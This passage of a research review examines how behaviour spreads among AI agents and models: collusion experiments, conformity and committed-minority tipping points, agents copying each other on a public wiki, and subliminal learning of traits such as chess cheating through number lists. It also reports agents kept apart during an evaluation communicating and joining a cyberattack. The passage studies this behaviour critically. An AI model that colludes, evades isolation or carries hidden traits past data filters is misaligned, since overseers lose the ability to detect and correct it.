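w = exp[−(t/η)^κ],

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how fast it fades, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory unused for 30 days has a weight of 0.37, and one unused for 90 days has a weight of 0.05.

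This rule would delete unused notes, but the most harmful memories may be the ones an agent uses most. If the customer-service agent consulted its note about refunds every day, t would reset to zero each time and the note would never expire. A safer version could measure t from the last time a person or an independent check confirmed the note was right.

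## Behaviour passed between AI systems

An agent's context can include what other agents wrote and did, so a habit can spread between agents without changing their weights. A habit can also enter a model's weights when a developer trains the model on text that another model generated. Both processes resemble cultural transmission. But agents that run on the same model often behave alike without any contact, so researchers face the same identification problem as in the village surveys.

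### The Alignment Tipping Process experiments

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained models to prefer one choice, then rewarded them for the other without changing their weights. Some models learned only from their own rewards, while others also saw what their peers did.

The agents that learned alone solved mathematics problems, either by writing code or by relying on reasoning. They lost 0.7 points for using code and 0.2 for reasoning, and a correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first spent up to five rounds on easy problems, which they could usually solve without code. Han and colleagues then tested them on 157 hard problems. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had been given extra training to use code, one with pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and the other with reinforcement learning (GRPO).

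| Model | Used code, no experience | Used code, after five rounds | Solved hard problems, no experience | Solved hard problems, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The extra DPO training made Qwen3-4B use code more often, but five rounds of experience erased the increase. After those rounds, the DPO version solved two fewer hard problems than the version without extra training, a difference that could easily be chance.

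It is also doubtful that the agents were misbehaving. They were instructed to maximise reward, and skipping code on easy problems was the right way to do so. A sample prompt lists the reward for a correct answer to a hard problem as 1.2 points. At that rate, using code increases the net reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points, whereas at 5 points a rise of more than 10 would be enough. If the agents saw the lower figure throughout, their instructions may often have required them to give up code.

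To study imitation, Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to "collude". If enough agents colluded, everyone's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, the colluders lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and the result.

When success required four colluders, 76.8% of agents without extra training colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. These figures match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions. Seven games with eight agents would produce 56 first-round decisions, so the sample was probably small. When success required two or four colluders, collusion increased from round to round, even among the trained agents. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required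 six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

The size of the reward mattered less than the number of colluders required. When six were required, collusion among agents without extra training rose only at the highest reward tested, an 80% gain.

These pay-offs are artificial, which limits what the result shows about harmful conduct. In the sample prompt, "colluding" means investing $1 million in a shared pool. Colluding breaks no stated rule and has no victim, and the agent is told to end with as much capital as possible. Only the researchers' training had discouraged it. The experiment shows that a trained preference can give way after a few successes, but not that agents would copy conduct they recognised as wrong.

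Imitation is also hard to separate from reward, because each agent saw its own gains as well as its peers' choices. The best evidence of imitation comes from the last agents to join. Collusion needed only four agents, so once five others were colluding, an agent earned the same whether or not it joined. It had no financial reason to join unless it expected others to drop out.

In a further test, eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number such as a noise limit, with some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly proposed values that did not move in their assigned direction. This happened most often when one side heavily outnumbered the other. A DPO version of Qwen3-4B mostly kept to its role throughout, so the effects of training do not always weaken. However, Han and colleagues counted even an unchanged proposal as a violation, and some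 of these may have been sensible compromises.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Groups of language models can also settle on a shared convention without being told to. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten names. Agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one name by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

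Much of this is explained by a simple rule of keeping a name after a match and switching after a failure. After the first meeting, Llama 3.1 70B kept its name 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. But groups also developed preferences that their members lacked, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed. Agents with no history chose about equally between the letters Q and M, yet their groups tended to settle on M.

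Critics objected that repeating a word that worked is trivial for a model, and that models may have learned from their training data how such games go. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this objection overlooks the group preferences and the tipping points. The answer is fair about the preferences, since repeating a successful word does not favour M over Q.

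To find the tipping points, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival name. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority. In experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. Names that groups tended to favour were harder to overturn, and groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents stopped using one unfavoured name even when no such agents were added. Developers therefore cannot rely on a single threshold for AI systems.

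The position of the committed agents also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using choice rules extracted from four models. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they had the most connections, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. In Ihara and Feldman's model of small families, a few people in teaching posts have a similar advantage.

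Committed agents don't always persuade the others. In the opinion experiments of *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn hardly moved the group's average opinion, but often prevented agreement. With Llama, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100% to zero. The naming game rewards agents for matching their partners, which may explain why committed agents are so effective there.

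De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority when nobody rewards them for it. Each agent saw everyone else's opinion and then chose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the chance of choosing the first position nearly always fitted

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

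Here m runs from −1, when all agents hold the second position, to 1, when all agents hold the first. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards the first position.

When β is 2 and h is 0.2, for example, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first position 69% of the time, and the group moves towards that position. But if fewer than about 28% of agents hold it at the start, the group usually settles with only about 6% holding it, even though every agent is biased towards it. The outcome depends on where the group begins, as in Denton and colleagues' model of contraception.

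More than 60% of the pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B could produce such a trap. On a question about how to classify gender, a group of 50 agents kept its new position after the researchers added 35 stubborn agents and later removed them. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers call the trapped state "misalignment", but the term means only that the group holds the opposite of the position it would choose if it started evenly split.

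*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents became more anti-social over repeated three-player games in which self-interest conflicted with the good of the group. Repeating the system prompt often made this worse, whereas Dongre and colleagues' reminders had helped a little in single conversations.

### Agents outside planned experiments

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during an evaluation communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined in the same cyberattack.

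A record from the previous month gives more detail about what agents copy. Agents that OpenAI was testing had begun leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only by reading the wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits made under 1,201 usernames.

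They found that agents copied pages roughly in proportion to how often they saw them. If a page made up a fifth of the recent edits, a newcomer had about a one in five chance of choosing it. Visibility mattered far more than popularity. Once a page had a few authors, gaining more, up to fifty, made it no more attractive. Usernames followed the same pattern. In a simple model, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from the last 30 names or, 7% of the time, inventing it. The model produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record. Researchers have used the same kind of model to describe changing fashions in human first names.

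The agents' shared habits explain some of the similarity. On pages that used only "confirmed" in lower case, 14% of newcomers still wrote it in capitals. But on pages that used only "#4" for the fourth round of a task, just 5% wrote "R4", an alternative coined on the wiki. Such invented terms are the best evidence of copying, because agents are unlikely to come up with them independently. The record shows what each agent could have read, but not what it did read.

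### Traits hidden in generated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal. They argued that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, training on almost any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

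More consequential traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that cheated at chess generate lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on other teachers' numbers. In another test, a teacher skilled at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on its answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

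These students could already cheat or count to some extent, so the training may have strengthened existing behaviour. To rule this out, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have encountered in earlier training. The student learned part of the function. Its answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92% for the teacher's. But this worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A student trained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function.

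Transfer often fails when the two models differ. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found none from OLMo to Qwen or from Qwen to OLMo. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found that a trait did not transfer if researchers could not produce it by pushing the model's internal activity in a single direction.

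Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless detected weak transfer between different models. When student and teacher were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. Most of these tests used very small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

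Transfer also depends on the training method and the test prompt. Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues got transfer with full retraining in a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also trained a student with Qwen's usual system prompt, and it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same prompt. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. A developer who tested the student without the prompt used in training could easily miss the trait.

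### Comparison with people

People choose whom to learn from, but the agents on the wiki mostly copied whatever was on the page in front of them. A model trained on generated text learns from whichever teacher its developer chose. None of these experiments properly tests prestige bias, which would require varying an agent's standing while keeping its behaviour the same. Conformist bias has better support, since De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured how agents respond to majorities of different sizes.

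An agent can also learn from many more others at once than a person can. The women in Alvergne and colleagues' Ethiopian survey named 2.7 close friends on average, while an agent on the wiki could see the last hundred edits, and agents in the conformity experiments saw the opinions of the whole group. In training, one teacher model can supply text for any number of student models. But agents built on one model share its leanings and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent sources.

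Copying follows success in some of these cases. Han and colleagues' agents colluded more after seeing collusion succeed and stopped after it failed. In the naming game, agents responded to their own successes and failures rather than to those of others. On the wiki, recent visibility explained most choices, but one username works about as well as another, so success had little chance to matter. Researchers often assume that people copy success. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), for example, models human learners as more likely to choose teachers who earned higher rewards. To test whether AI agents also copy success, researchers could show them methods that differ in both visibility and results.

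Human and AI transmission differ most in what limits the spread of a harmful habit. People with a small-family norm have fewer children to teach it to, but a bad habit does not by itself reduce the number of copies of an AI agent, because a company decides how many to run. If users like the habit, the company may run more.

Developers and website owners therefore have to do the selecting, and they can be slow. The wiki's moderator eventually deleted almost everything the agents had written, but the median page stayed up for about fifteen days, many times the lifespan of any agent that might read it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a slower case. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, partly because a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured such metaphors. The habit spread beyond that personality, and OpenAI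 found many examples in the text used to train GPT-5.5. Training on text written by models may have reinforced the habit, although OpenAI did not measure how much.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that mentioned the creatures, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. The habit was harmless, and users could see it. Filtering for words would not remove a preference carried by lists of numbers, and a developer who did not know about the preference would have no reason to look for it.
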